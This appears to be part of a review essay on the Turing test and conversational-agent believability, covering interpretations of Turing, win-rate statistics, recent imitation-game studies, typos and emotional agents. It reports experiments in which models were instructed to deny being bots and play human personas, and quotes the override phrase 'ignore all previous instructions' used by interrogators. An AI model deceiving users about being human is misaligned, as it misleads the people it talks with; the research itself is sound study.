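A machine can win the imitation game even if the interrogator finds neither participant convincing, because the interrogator only has to judge it the more likely human of the two. Its win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human, therefore measures how human it seems compared with the other participant. The two-party test is closer to identity believability in that both concern what a person believes about a single agent.

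### Why would fooling people show that a machine thinks?

On the usual, behaviourist view, thinking is nothing more than behaving as a thinker does, and the imitation game tests for that behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block, a critic of the test, described its conception of intelligence as a disposition to give sensible replies to whatever anybody says.

Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, thinks that the behaviourist reading fits the imitation game badly. The game scores the interrogator's decisions, and an interrogator who mistakes the machine for the human may be gullible. A tester who cared only about the machine's behaviour could give it a list of tasks, without hiding it, bringing in a human rival or requiring it to pretend to be human.

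The philosopher James Moor proposed interpreting the test inductively, so that passing is good evidence of thinking but not proof of it. People infer that others think because thinking explains their behavior, and they could infer the same about a computer. Later failures could then weaken the evidence from an early success.

In *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Proudfoot objects that we learn nothing about intelligence from Moor's reading except that success in the game indicates it. She also points to the BBC discussion, where Newman took the rules to forbid going behind the scenes to criticise the machine's method, and Turing did not correct him. This second objection seems weak, because a rule against opening the machine doesn't stop its answers from being evidence about what is inside, just as a doctor can learn about a patient's lungs by listening to the chest.

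Proudfoot's own reading starts from the last section of the 1948 report, "Intelligence as an emotional concept". Turing wrote there that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, we are little tempted to call it intelligent. So two people may disagree about the same machine because one of them has worked out its rules. Weizenbaum relied on this effect when he explained how ELIZA worked so that it would stop seeming magical. Turing describes the chess experiment immediately after this passage.

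Philosophers today would call such a concept response-dependent, meaning that whether it applies to something depends on how certain observers respond in certain conditions. On a response-dependence theory of colour, a standard example, a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. Proudfoot argues that Turing thought of intelligence in the same way, so that a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game played in the actual world.

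The qualification "average" excludes experts on machines, who know too much about how programs work. "Unrestricted" means that the machine has to cope with almost any topic, so skill at chess is not enough. "In the actual world" deals with Block's counterexample, an imaginary machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation. Such a machine might pass without any intelligence, but its table of replies would be too large to exist. The criterion treats success in the game as sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, since Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might do badly.

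Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, agrees that Turing treated intelligence as response-dependent, but argues that Proudfoot has chosen the wrong model. On what Wheeler calls the transparency model, being red is just looking red to the right people in the right light. By contrast, people first picked out water by how it looks, feels and tastes, but what makes something water is that it is H2O. Wheeler calls this the reference-fixing model and thinks it suits Turing better. On this model, we provisionally count the machine as intelligent because of the interrogator's verdict, presuming that it has the kind of computational organisation that underlies intelligence. If it turns out not to, we can withdraw the verdict, as we would on finding that a nugget was fool's gold.

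Wheeler has several reasons for preferring this model. Turing gave the properties of the object as much weight as the observer's state of mind, yet on the transparency model the machine's inner workings do not count as evidence. On that model, an expert who refuses to call any program intelligent would be wrong merely for disagreeing with people who know less. Wheeler also sees a risk of circularity. Judging that something is intelligent takes intelligence, so an account of intelligence in terms of such judgments may explain very little. A similar account of colour avoids this problem because it rests on a sensation. Wheeler presents the circularity as a difficulty that Proudfoot would have to address, but does not claim that it refutes her.

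In the BBC discussion, Turing also said that once we see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, we stop regarding it as thinking and see only "unimaginative donkey-work". Proudfoot takes this to show that, for Turing, no inner process could constitute thinking. Wheeler thinks it helps explain why experts make bad judges. The text doesn't settle the matter, and Turing may not have written it to support such close interpretation. His friend Robin Gandy said that Turing intended the 1950 paper more as propaganda than as a "penetrating contribution to philosophy".

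This dispute matters less for research on believability than one might expect, because Proudfoot and Wheeler agree that the game records the interrogator's response. They disagree about what we can infer about the machine from that response.

### Anthropomorphism and the human rival

If intelligence depends partly on how observers respond, one worry is that people respond to many things as if they had minds. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, trace back to 1964 the complaint that the test is too easy because a superficial program could fool judges who are prone to anthropomorphise. Turing already knew about this tendency in 1948, when he wrote that people who play chess against a paper machine definitely feel that their opponent is "something alive".

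Proudfoot argues that the design of the game addresses this worry. People see minds in machines too readily, so the impression that a machine has a mind is poor evidence that it does. A test that relies on people's impressions must therefore keep this tendency from helping the machine. The imitation game does so partly by giving the interrogator a reason to resist it, since the interrogator's job is to identify the machine and being fooled is embarrassing. Judges at the early Loebner contests were extremely suspicious and would rather have mistaken a human for a machine than the reverse.

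The game also makes the machine compete with a human. An interrogator who senses a mind behind any fluent message will sense one behind the human's messages too. Proudfoot reasons that, over enough games, this tendency affects both contestants equally, so it gives the machine no advantage when the interrogator has to choose between them.

Comparing the machine with a rival seems to matter more than the embarrassment. Suspicion alone would only replace one bias with another, and Wheeler reports that judges who meet their partners one at a time regularly mistake humans for machines. A comparison cancels both excessive suspicion and excessive generosity. Proudfoot can therefore distrust people's impressions of machines and still define intelligence in terms of them, because an impression counts only in conditions that remove the known distortions, just as something can look red under a red lamp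 without being red.

But the cancelling works only if anthropomorphism affects both contestants equally, which Proudfoot assumes. A program might be better than people at eliciting it, for example by being warm and attentive while its human rival gives bored, one-word answers. Interrogators may also share mistaken ideas about how people write. If they all believe that only humans make spelling mistakes, a program that makes them on purpose will benefit even when compared with a real human. So the three-party game removes an interrogator's general leniency towards machines, but a program can still exploit particular mistakes that interrogators make.

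### What the second partner changes, in numbers

Suppose a judge answers "human" 70% of the time, whether the partner is a human or a machine. In a two-party test, a machine will pass with this judge 70% of the time, even though the judge cannot tell it from a human. A more suspicious judge, who answers "human" only 20% of the time, would fail the same machine 80% of the time. In a three-party test, each judge must choose one of the two partners as the human. Both judges will choose the machine as the human in half of the games, provided that the organisers randomly assign the labels X and Y to the partners.

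A simple model covers the cases in which the judge can tell the two apart to some extent. Let *m* be the probability that the machine strikes the judge as human and *h* the probability that the human does, and assume that the two impressions are independent. If only one partner seems human, the judge picks that one. If both do, or neither does, the judge tosses a coin. The machine's win rate is then

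*m*(1 − *h*) + ½[*mh* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *h*)] = ½ + ½(*m* − *h*).

Leniency that raises *m* and *h* by the same amount drops out, and only the difference between them counts.

| How often each partner seems human | Machine's pass rate, two-party test | Machine's win rate, three-party test |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 70%, human 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Machine 20%, human 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Machine 70%, human 90% | 70% | 40% |

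The same machine score of 70% appears in the top and bottom rows. In the top row the judge cannot distinguish the machine from a person, and in the bottom row the judge has some success. A two-party result shows which situation applies only if the experimenters also report how often judges recognised the real humans. (Real interrogators can compare degrees of human-likeness instead of tossing a coin, so they may well do better than this model.)

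Jones and Bergen's first study of GPT-4 shows how much this matters. In 2023 they ran a public two-party test online, with conversations of up to five minutes, and tried several prompts for the model. With the best prompt, judges took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games, which almost meets a 50% threshold. But judges recognised the human participants as human in 66% of games, so a program indistinguishable from those people should also have scored about 66%, 16 points more than GPT-4 did. In the simple model above, these two figures would give GPT-4 a win rate of about 42% in a three-party game.

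In a two-party test, a machine would score 50% if judges guessed at random. That is the right standard only if judges also call real people human half of the time, and these judges did not. Jones and Bergen nevertheless used 50% as the pass mark in a follow-up study in 2024 and concluded that GPT-4 had passed. Temtsin and colleagues report that judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of conversations and recognised the humans in 67%, which put the model 13 percentage points behind. The result is now outdated as a measure of the technology, since by 2025 interrogators in a three-party test were picking a newer model as the human more often than the real person.

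A two-party test with a proper human baseline remains useful because people normally meet a conversational agent without a human to compare it with. If the experimenters assign partners at random, a lenient judge is as likely to get a human as a machine, so the difference between the two pass rates is informative, while the machine's pass rate alone is not.

### Objections to the test as a measure

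The imitation game relies on fallible judges. ELIZA impressed ordinary people in the 1960s, so the test may only show how easily people are impressed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that those people were not playing the game. A program must pass as human over many trials, under questioning by someone who knows that one of the two partners is a machine. Repeated trials reduce the effect of one interrogator's poor judgment, but they cannot correct a mistake that most interrogators share.

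The objection is more serious if the game is meant to detect thinking than if it is meant to measure identity believability. Identity believability concerns what users believe, and users are fallible, so an experiment that used only infallible judges would measure something else. Researchers should therefore choose judges who resemble the users they want to study.

Another complaint is that the game is unfair because the machine has to deceive the interrogator, for example by inventing a childhood, while the human only has to be honest. A machine, no matter how intelligent, would lose if it refused to lie and the interrogator asked whether it was a machine.

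Defenders of the imitation game as a test of thinking need only reply that passing is sufficient for thinking but not necessary, so the honest machine's failure proves nothing about its intelligence. Turing's comparison also partly offsets the unfairness, because the machine only has to do as well as the man in the original game, who must also deceive the judge while competing against a woman who can tell the truth. This allowance is lost when the machine passes only if judges do no better than chance at telling it from a human.

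The complaint has more force when researchers interpret a failure. Temtsin and colleagues chose their program by asking candidates "Are you a bot?" and rejecting any that said yes, and they told GPT-4-Turbo to deny being a robot. Without such instructions, a model might fail because its developers had trained it to say what it is, and researchers couldn't tell from the result how well it could have imitated a person. The imitation game therefore tests a model together with its instructions.

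The human contestant also affects the result. A person who jokes around or pretends to be a robot makes it easy for the machine to win, and Temtsin and colleagues had to exclude some trials because players had misunderstood their roles. Organisers handle this role differently, partly because Turing left details open. According to RWTH Aachen's *What Role Does the Hidden Human Play in the Turing Test?*, some readers of Turing think that the hidden players can see each other's contributions. The human could then point out the machine's mistakes, which would make the game considerably harder for the machine.

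A statistical objection is that passing means confirming a null result, namely that interrogators cannot tell the machine from a human. An experiment with too few games can easily miss a real difference. Interrogators who can spot the machine 65% of the time will typically be right in about 13 games out of 20, which is not significantly different from guessing, so a careless experimenter could announce that the machine had passed.

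Temtsin and colleagues propose replacing the game between the man and the woman with chance, but their proposal rests on a null result. They had only 37 games, so their figure of 43% is compatible with a true rate from about 29% to 59%.

The remedy is to run more games and to decide beforehand how small a difference will be treated as no difference. About 400 games are enough to estimate a win rate to within five percentage points. Including a weak program such as ELIZA also helps. If interrogators cannot identify even ELIZA as a program, they are probably not trying, and their failure to identify a better program means little.

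A win rate well above 50% avoids the problem because it is a positive finding, but it does not show that the machine and the human were indistinguishable. Interrogators who pick the machine as the human in 70% of games can evidently tell the two apart, but they are wrong about which one is the person.

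## How often are current agents taken for people, and what do judges go by?

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), interrogators chatted with another person and with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, at the same time. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games. Jones and Bergen also recorded what the interrogators asked and what reasons they gave.

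### Five minutes with a person and a machine

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human "witness" competing with the machine. The interrogator had up to five minutes to chat with both witnesses on a split screen, then said which witness was human, how confident they were, and why. Across the 1,023 games the typical conversation had eight messages, so interrogators based most verdicts on about four replies from each witness.

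GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B were each tested with two prompts. The short prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator it was human, and gave it the rules and some recent news. The longer prompt also told it to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona and these two models because they had done best in a trial of five prompts and seven models. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had only the short prompt. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that interrogators could spot a weak program.

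| Machine witness | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 won 111 of 147 games on Prolific and 74 of 107 among the undergraduates, for a total of 185 of 254, or 72.8%. If interrogators had guessed at random, it would have won about 127 games, with a standard deviation of 8, so its total was more than seven standard deviations above chance. Given the sample size, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 67% to 78%. Each interrogator met this version of GPT-4.5 at most once, so a few gullible people cannot have produced the result.

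Llama's 56% is harder to interpret because it averages two groups with different results. Prolific workers picked Llama over the real person significantly more than half the time. The undergraduates' 45% comes from only 108 games and is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 36% to 55%, so they may have recognised Llama somewhat better than chance. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could test a supposed fellow student on the latest slang or on where to get lunch on campus. If so, this didn't help them identify GPT-4.5.

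Without the persona, both models lost most of their games, and GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Its 73% win rate with the persona therefore depended heavily on the instructions.

A machine can seem human more often than people do. Jones and Bergen suggest this happens because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and AI systems write, and a program can fit that idea better than a particular person does. The human witnesses also had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that the witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

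### How the figures have changed since 2023

Two years earlier, the company AI21 Labs had put a two-party test online as a game, which *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes. Players chatted for two minutes, in messages of at most 100 characters, and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. More than 1.5 million people played in the first month. They guessed correctly in 68% of games overall, 60% of games with bots and 73% of games with people.

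Jannai and colleagues called players' 60% success rate at identifying bots "not much higher than chance", but players took only 40% of the bots for human, compared with 73% of the people. At those rates, the simple model of the three-party game predicts that bots would win about a third of the time. That estimate may be too high, because some players pretended to be bots for fun, which made real people harder to recognise.

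The bots ran on several models, including GPT-4, and had their own personas. GPT-4.5's 73% therefore suggests progress between 2023 and 2025, though the format, players and instructions changed along with the models.

### Do longer games expose the machine?

Temtsin and colleagues ran an untimed experiment at the University of Canterbury in which interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine in 36 of 37 games. The interrogators needed 14 minutes on average. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, the August 2026 reissue of their paper on the experiment, Temtsin and colleagues argue that short time limits may explain why other researchers' models passed.

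Their data give this explanation little support. Game length did not predict whether the interrogator was right. Only four games ended within five minutes, and the interrogator was right in all four.

Jones and Bergen also repeated their test with 205 Prolific workers and conversations fixed at 15 minutes, enough for about 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of 150 games, only just significantly above chance, and Llama won 56% of 151. ELIZA won 17%.

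Temtsin and colleagues point out that GPT-5's margin is narrower than GPT-4.5's was, but the model and the time limit changed together, so we can't tell from this comparison which mattered. Llama allows a fairer comparison because both versions of the test used the same persona for it and people from the same website. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%. That drop could well be chance (p ≈ 0.11), although interrogators in the five-minute experiments also identified Llama correctly more often when they talked to it for longer. Extra time may help people a little, but it did not help them enough to pick out the human.

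The difference in instructions seems a better explanation of what happened in Canterbury. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to write in formal language, in no more than two sentences, but also to make frequent grammatical errors and leave out punctuation, which is a strange way for a student to chat. The model also claimed to study at the university where the interrogators and human players studied or worked, so the interrogators could question it about a place they knew. But GPT-4-Turbo's win rate of 3% is far below even ELIZA's in the American experiments. The interrogators in Canterbury, who worked in a supervised room after a practice session, may have tried harder. The experiment did not include ELIZA or another weak program for comparison, so it is hard to tell.

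Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected that a machine would not pass as human in Finnish, because models have much less Finnish than English to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the written standard. Thirty-six people played an untimed game in May 2026. Each question went both to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2, and the two answers appeared together. The researchers had the model suggest instructions instead of writing a persona themselves, and its suggestions described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types fast on a phone, sometimes leaves sentences incomplete and never uses lists.

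Of the judges' 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The machine passed under the criterion that Segersven and Henttonen had registered in advance.

Judges were right 17 times out of 33, which fits a true accuracy of about 35% to 68%. That rules out easy detection but not a moderate ability to tell the model from a human. The software gave the model the length of the human's answer so that length would not give it away. Although the games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, judges asked only about five questions each, partly because they were answering another judge's questions on the same screen. They saw fewer replies than Jones and Bergen's interrogators did in 15 minutes.

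### Speech, groups and everyday use

People have recognised machines much more easily by voice. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded volunteers talking with nine speech systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, usually for 20 to 60 seconds. Then 397 people listened to these recordings and to conversations between humans, and judged whether the second speaker was a person. Listeners took the machine for human 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system. They recognised real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

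The true gap may be even wider, because Li and colleagues threw out recordings in which a system revealed what it was, evened out the pauses between speakers, and removed many human conversations with interruptions, which the systems could not imitate. However, the listeners only overheard conversations and could not ask questions.

In ratings of the recordings, the systems came close to people in logic and memory but fell short in rhythm, stress, emotional expression and the small imperfections of speech, such as "um" and audible breaths. Scripted conversations read by speech-synthesis software fooled listeners more often than most of the nine systems did, so an artificial-sounding voice doesn't seem to be the whole problem. Li and colleagues finished collecting these judgments in September 2025, so the systems tested are now more than a year old.

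People also don't usually meet agents in Turing's arrangement of one interrogator and two witnesses. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models held group discussions and judged whether each of the others was human, and the people still sometimes took models for humans. In *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human*, 92 people talked to a chatbot called HeartBot for an average of 13 minutes, not as part of a guessing game. Afterwards, 31 of them (34%) said they had been talking to a human. They also rated its messages as more human than the other participants did, but this is weak evidence that the messages caused their belief, since anyone who believes a person wrote the messages is likely to rate them that way.

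By late 2026, a language model with suitable instructions can be taken for human about as often as real people are in written conversations of 5 to 15 minutes, and the best result is well above chance. Nobody has yet shown the same for speech. Jones and Bergen leave two harder tests to future work, one with conversations of an hour or more and one with experts in AI or psychology as interrogators. Their survey gives no strong reason to expect that expertise would help, since interrogators who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently better at telling models from people.

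### What interrogators ask and what they say

Turing imagined his interrogator asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry. Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly chatted. They made small talk in 61% of games, asking witnesses about their day or their job, and in 50% they probed social and emotional qualities such as opinions, humour and feelings. They asked outright whether a witness was human in 19% of games and tested its awareness of its surroundings, such as the weather, in 13%. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. (One game could count under several of these.)

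The interrogators' reasons followed the same pattern. The most common kind, at 27%, concerned linguistic style, such as that a witness "had a typo". Another 23% concerned the flow of the conversation, such as whether a witness kept dodging questions. Interrogators cited knowledge and reasoning far less often. Many gave only a gut feeling, such as "can just tell". In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), interrogators who had to recognise somebody they knew also relied on writing style, along with personality and biographical facts.

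Interrogators were most often right when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried to override the model's instructions with a "jailbreak" like "ignore all previous instructions", though few did either. They were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Jones and Bergen suggest that models are trained on so much text about experiences like being in love or feeling wind on one's face that they can easily write about them.

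Interrogators were most often right when their reasons concerned how a witness handled questions, such as always asking one back, or what a witness did not know. Ignorance would count against a witness in a test of intelligence, but here it helped identify the human. One interrogator chose correctly because the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know".

Similar reasoning misled some interrogators about ELIZA, which was judged human 23% of the time. They picked it because it was nothing like the AI they were used to. One thought an AI would not be so rude, and another took its replies for sarcasm. GPT-4o is far more capable, but sounding exactly like the AI interrogators expected probably hurt it.

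These are correlations. The interrogators who typed nonsense may have been better at the game in general, and their other questions may explain their success. Bergen says in UC San Diego's press release *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making humanlike mistakes. He may be right, but the experiment compared whole personas and did not vary the mistakes separately.

### Accuracy and leniency

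The very large number of games in "Human or Not?" makes it possible to check some of these habits. Jannai and colleagues report how often players who behaved in a certain way correctly identified people and bots. The table converts these figures into the percentage of people and the percentage of bots that players took for human, and gives the gap between the two.

| What the player did | People taken for human | Bots taken for human | Gap |
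|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 73% | 40% | 33 points |
| Talked about social media trends | 80% | 45% | 35 points |
| Was very polite | 81% | 48% | 33 points |
| Was rude or vulgar | 76% | 36% | 40 points |
| Asked for things an AI usually refuses | 75% | 35% | 40 points |

Players who talked about trends or were very polite correctly identified human partners more often than average, but they also mistook more bots for humans. They were more inclined to answer "human" and hardly any better at telling the two apart. Players who were rude or made forbidden requests were better at telling humans from bots, perhaps because models at the time usually refused such requests, or perhaps because these players were more experienced. Rudeness also helped bots pass as human, as players correctly identified vulgar bots only 52% of the time.

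Language misled the Finnish judges in particular. Half of them first looked at how the answers were written, and judgments based mainly on the writing were wrong more often than right. Judgments based on signs of a personal life, or on what language models can and cannot do, were right somewhat more often than wrong. These categories are rough, because the two researchers at first classified 39% of the judgments differently.

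In one exchange, a judge asked two respondents what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. One said not to stress so much about what others think, and the other recommended taking up exercise early and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge ignored the advice and picked the first respondent as the human because that answer was missing a comma and used a colloquial verb form.

Sixteen judges cited colloquial Finnish in 23 judgments, always as a sign of a human. They were right in 2 of these judgments, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. In earlier games of this type, where people pretended to belong to a social group, language had been the most reliable way to catch an impostor, because outsiders often get the local way of speaking slightly wrong. ChatGPT evidently did not make such mistakes, and Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the judges failed because they underestimated ChatGPT.

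That is plausible, but the reasons people give do not prove what caused their verdicts. A judge who picked the machine on a hunch could still have cited its casual language afterwards, because the machine was instructed to use it. Jones and Bergen's interrogators also gave their reasons after deciding, and some admitted that they couldn't explain the decision. Both studies establish that people look at and talk about style and social manner much more than intelligence.

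When judges mistake an agent for a person, they may be missing signs that could be detected. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gave language models pairs of written dialogues and asked which one was between two humans. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So at least in those dialogues, the machines wrote differently from people in ways that another machine could often detect.

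### Do typing errors make an agent seem human?

Several researchers have tested whether typing errors affect how people judge a chatbot by changing the errors and keeping everything else the same. The early results contradicted the popular belief that typos make a chatbot seem more human. In *I Believe in a Thing Called Bot*, Westerman, Cross and Lindmark (2018) varied the typos and capitalised words in a chatbot's answers to a fixed set of questions. A researcher was actually running the chatbot, and typos worsened people's perceptions of it. *Beyond Words* (Zhou and Hu, 2024), a review of research on chatbots that make typing errors, reports that most studies found lower ratings of humanness and social presence.

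In *Imperfectly Human*, people found customer service agents more human and more helpful if the agents made a typo and then corrected it than if they made no typo or left one uncorrected. The paper reports five main experiments and has 3,399 participants in total, including those from supplementary studies and pilot data. One explanation is that an uncorrected typo might come from a careless person or a faulty program, whereas a correction suggests that somebody reread the message and cared about it.

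Zhou and Hu tested visible corrections in ChatGPT's replies, which their software displayed as if someone were typing them. One version hesitated, deleted words and replaced them. Participants called it natural and thoughtful, and preferred it to a version that typed quickly without stopping. They liked a third version, which hesitated but never edited, least of all, and some found it "dumb". The software picked most of its edits at random, for example by swapping a word for a dictionary synonym, so participants were reading thoughtfulness into the edits, much as ELIZA's users read understanding into its replies.

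This small preliminary study did not measure identity believability, because its participants were comparing three chatbots. Typos may affect identity believability differently from ratings of how human-like a chatbot seems, since people who know the agent is a program see a misspelt word as a malfunction, while people who are unsure can treat it as evidence of whether the agent is human.

Evidence from guessing games loosely fits this idea. In 26,000 "Human or Not?" conversations that included a comment about spelling, players identified bots 54.7% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Jannai and colleagues suspect that players noticed a mistake in the bot's message and concluded that a person had made it. They did not report how often these players recognised human partners, so the players may just have been more inclined to judge any partner human. Errors are not enough by themselves,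 since GPT-4-Turbo had instructions to make them in Canterbury but fooled only one of 37 interrogators.

The meaning of such signs may also change with the technology. *Judgment of the Humanness of an Interlocutor* analysed Loebner Prize conversations from years when the competing programs were much weaker. Spelling and grammar mistakes made no apparent difference to the judges, who gave higher ratings to partners who wrote more and used more sophisticated words. The instructions that helped ChatGPT pass in Finland called for nearly the opposite, short answers that were not too perfect. Many people now associate fluent, well-organised writing with AI.

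*In an age of AI, do typos signal authenticity?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes Nicole Ellison, an expert on online communication, who thinks a typo can now show that the writer cared enough to write the message without AI. This is an opinion, not an experimental finding, and typos are very easy to fake. In 2023, one "Human or Not?" bot, playing a production worker from Rio de Janeiro called Maria, already had instructions to misspell words and never use capital letters.

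## Does showing emotion make an agent more believable?

Jones and Bergen's interrogators often asked witnesses about their opinions, humour and feelings, presumably because they expected a machine to struggle with such questions. The idea that artificial characters need emotions is older than these experiments, and the people who first argued for it wanted audiences to care about a character, not to mistake it for a person.

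### An argument from animation

In *The Role of Emotion in Believable Agents* (1994), Bates suggested that artificial intelligence researchers who wanted lifelike creatures should learn from Disney's animators, above all about emotion. In the 1930s those animators had learned to make drawings that seemed to think, decide and act of their own accord. An audience can't see what a character wants, but it can see the character cheer up when things go well and sulk when they don't. These reactions show that events matter to the character, which makes it seem alive. They also keep the audience interested, because people won't care what happens if the character doesn't seem to.

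In Pixar's short film *Luxo Jr.* (1986), a small desk lamp bounces on a ball until it bursts, then hangs its head. The lamp has no face and never speaks, but viewers can tell that it wanted the ball.

Bates wanted agents' emotions to be well timed and clearly expressed. Animators decide what a character feels at each moment, show that feeling in how the character thinks and moves, and give the audience time to take it in. A chatbot that prints "I'm so sad!" and goes straight on to the weather has named a feeling without showing that anything mattered to it.

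Scott Neal Reilly, another member of the Oz Project, appealed to fiction in *Building Emotional Characters for Interactive Drama* (1994). People call unemotional characters in novels and films "flat" and don't find them very believable. Reilly expected, but had not shown, that the same would be true of computer characters. Buster Keaton's face hardly moved, yet audiences had no trouble seeing what his characters wanted. His example is consistent with Bates's argument, which depends on whether the character visibly cares, but it gives designers reason to doubt that displaying more emotion is always better.

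The argument concerns character believability, and its evidence is the experience of animators. Unlike users of a conversational agent, the animators' audiences could not talk to the characters.

### How Reilly's emotion model worked

Reilly wrote an emotion program called Em for the Oz characters and described it in his doctoral thesis, *Believable Social and Emotional Agents* (1996). Em adapts a theory published in 1988 by the psychologists Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, in which emotions arise from judgments. People judge whether events help or hinder their goals, whether actions meet their standards, and whether they like particular people and things.

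When something happens in the simulated world, Em compares it with the character's goals. The character feels joy if a goal succeeds and distress if it fails. The prospect of success or failure produces hope or fear. More important goals produce stronger emotions, and the strength of hope and fear also depends on how likely the outcome seems. The emotion then affects what the character does until it fades.

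Suppose Orla, the invented ship's cook on the museum's tablet, ran on Em. Her author has given her the goal of making the captain complain about his oversalted porridge and marked that goal as very important. A visitor types that in the captain's diary, which the museum owns, he calls her porridge the best thing about the voyage.

For Orla, the news means that eleven years of effort have failed, although most cooks would be delighted by it. The program therefore produces strong distress, and she replies, "Well. That's a lot of salt wasted, then." When the visitor asks about hammocks, she answers in four words, but a few minutes later she is her usual self again.

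If the diary had revealed that the captain secretly fed the porridge to the ship's cat, Orla would also have somebody to blame. Em would combine Orla's distress with her disapproval of what the captain did, making her angry at him.

Orla's author decides how she behaves when she is angry. The Oz group wrote its characters in a language called Hap. Mateas explains that the author gives a character goals and several behaviours that might achieve each one, and specifies when each behaviour is appropriate. These conditions can include what has just happened and how the character is feeling, so one cook might shout when she is angry while another becomes very polite. This mattered to the Oz group because it wanted artists to control how a particular character behaved.

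Em is probably unnecessary for a two-minute visit. A rule that makes Orla take offence whenever a message contains the word "porridge" would look much the same, except that she would also take offence when a visitor innocently asked for the recipe. Em works better in situations the author did not foresee, provided the program can determine what an event means for the character's goals. This is much easier in a simulated world, where the software already has a record of what happened, than in open conversation, where it first has to interpret the visitor's sentence.

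### Emotions that do not fit

In *On Making Believable Emotional Agents Believable* (2003), Ortony argued that an agent's emotions have to suit the situation, both in kind and in strength. They also have to suit the agent's character and be consistent with its earlier reactions. He saw personality as the source of this coherence because it makes an individual's reactions consistent from one situation to the next.

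Orla could fail to meet any of these conditions. Bursting into tears because a visitor misspelled her name would be out of proportion. Most cooks would be delighted by the diary, but delight would be out of character for her. If she spoke sweetly of the captain the next morning, a returning visitor would wonder what had happened to her grudge.

Bates's argument implies that a misplaced emotion can do more harm than none. People use emotions to work out what a character cares about and how it has understood events, so the wrong emotion leads them to conclude that it cares about the wrong things or has understood nothing. If a customer tells her bank that her father has died and she needs to close his account, a reply that only lists the necessary documents is cold, but she can take it as businesslike. A reply of "Great! I'd be so happy to help you with that today!" is hard to interpret charitably.

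A neutral reply lets users imagine a suitable attitude behind it, as ELIZA's users imagined that it understood them. This is an inference, not a measured effect, and someone who expects little of a bank's chatbot may only be mildly annoyed. Clay and colleagues cite research for the related claim that people who anthropomorphise an agent feel uncomfortable when it makes an elementary mistake, such as a nonsensical remark.

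Some later chatbots produced emotional language in ways that made a poor fit more likely. The Emotional Chatting Machine, one of the systems Clay and colleagues survey, uses a neural network to write replies that express a given category of emotion, drawing partly on a separate vocabulary of emotional words. Another method, Sentiment Look-Ahead, rewards a model for replies that improve the user's mood.

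Neither method gives the agent anything of its own to care about. The second would have Orla respond to the news about the diary by trying to cheer up the visitor.

Clay and colleagues propose tracking the agent's emotional state so that it stays consistent with the whole conversation, rather than only responding to the emotion in the latest message. This would help meet Ortony's requirement that emotions agree with the agent's history. It would not be enough by itself, because an agent with consistent emotions can still express one that doesn't suit the situation, such as cheerfulness about a funeral.

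### A correlation between emotion and believability

Clay and colleagues cite *Designing an Emotionally Realistic Chatbot Framework* (Sutoyo, Chowanda and colleagues, 2019) as evidence that emotion makes a chatbot more believable. The framework combines AIML and information states. AIML is a markup language for pairing patterns in the user's message with reply templates, roughly as Weizenbaum did in ELIZA. An information state is a running record of the conversation that a program reads before it replies.

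Clay and colleagues report a significant correlation between believability and emotional variables, "as compared with" an agent that lacked them. This wording mixes a correlation with a comparison between agents, and the two would support different conclusions. They also give no sample size and do not say what users were asked.

If users who rated a chatbot as more emotional also rated it as more believable, that correlation would be weak evidence that emotion made it believable. A user who enjoyed the conversation might rate everything highly, and a user who already found the chatbot convincing might credit it with feelings for that reason.

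An experiment could randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot that expresses emotion or to the same chatbot without it. If one group found the chatbot more believable, that would support a causal claim about the emotional version as a whole. The emotion itself might not be the cause, because emotional replies are often longer and more varied than neutral ones. An experimenter could control for this by replacing each emotional remark with a neutral one of similar length.

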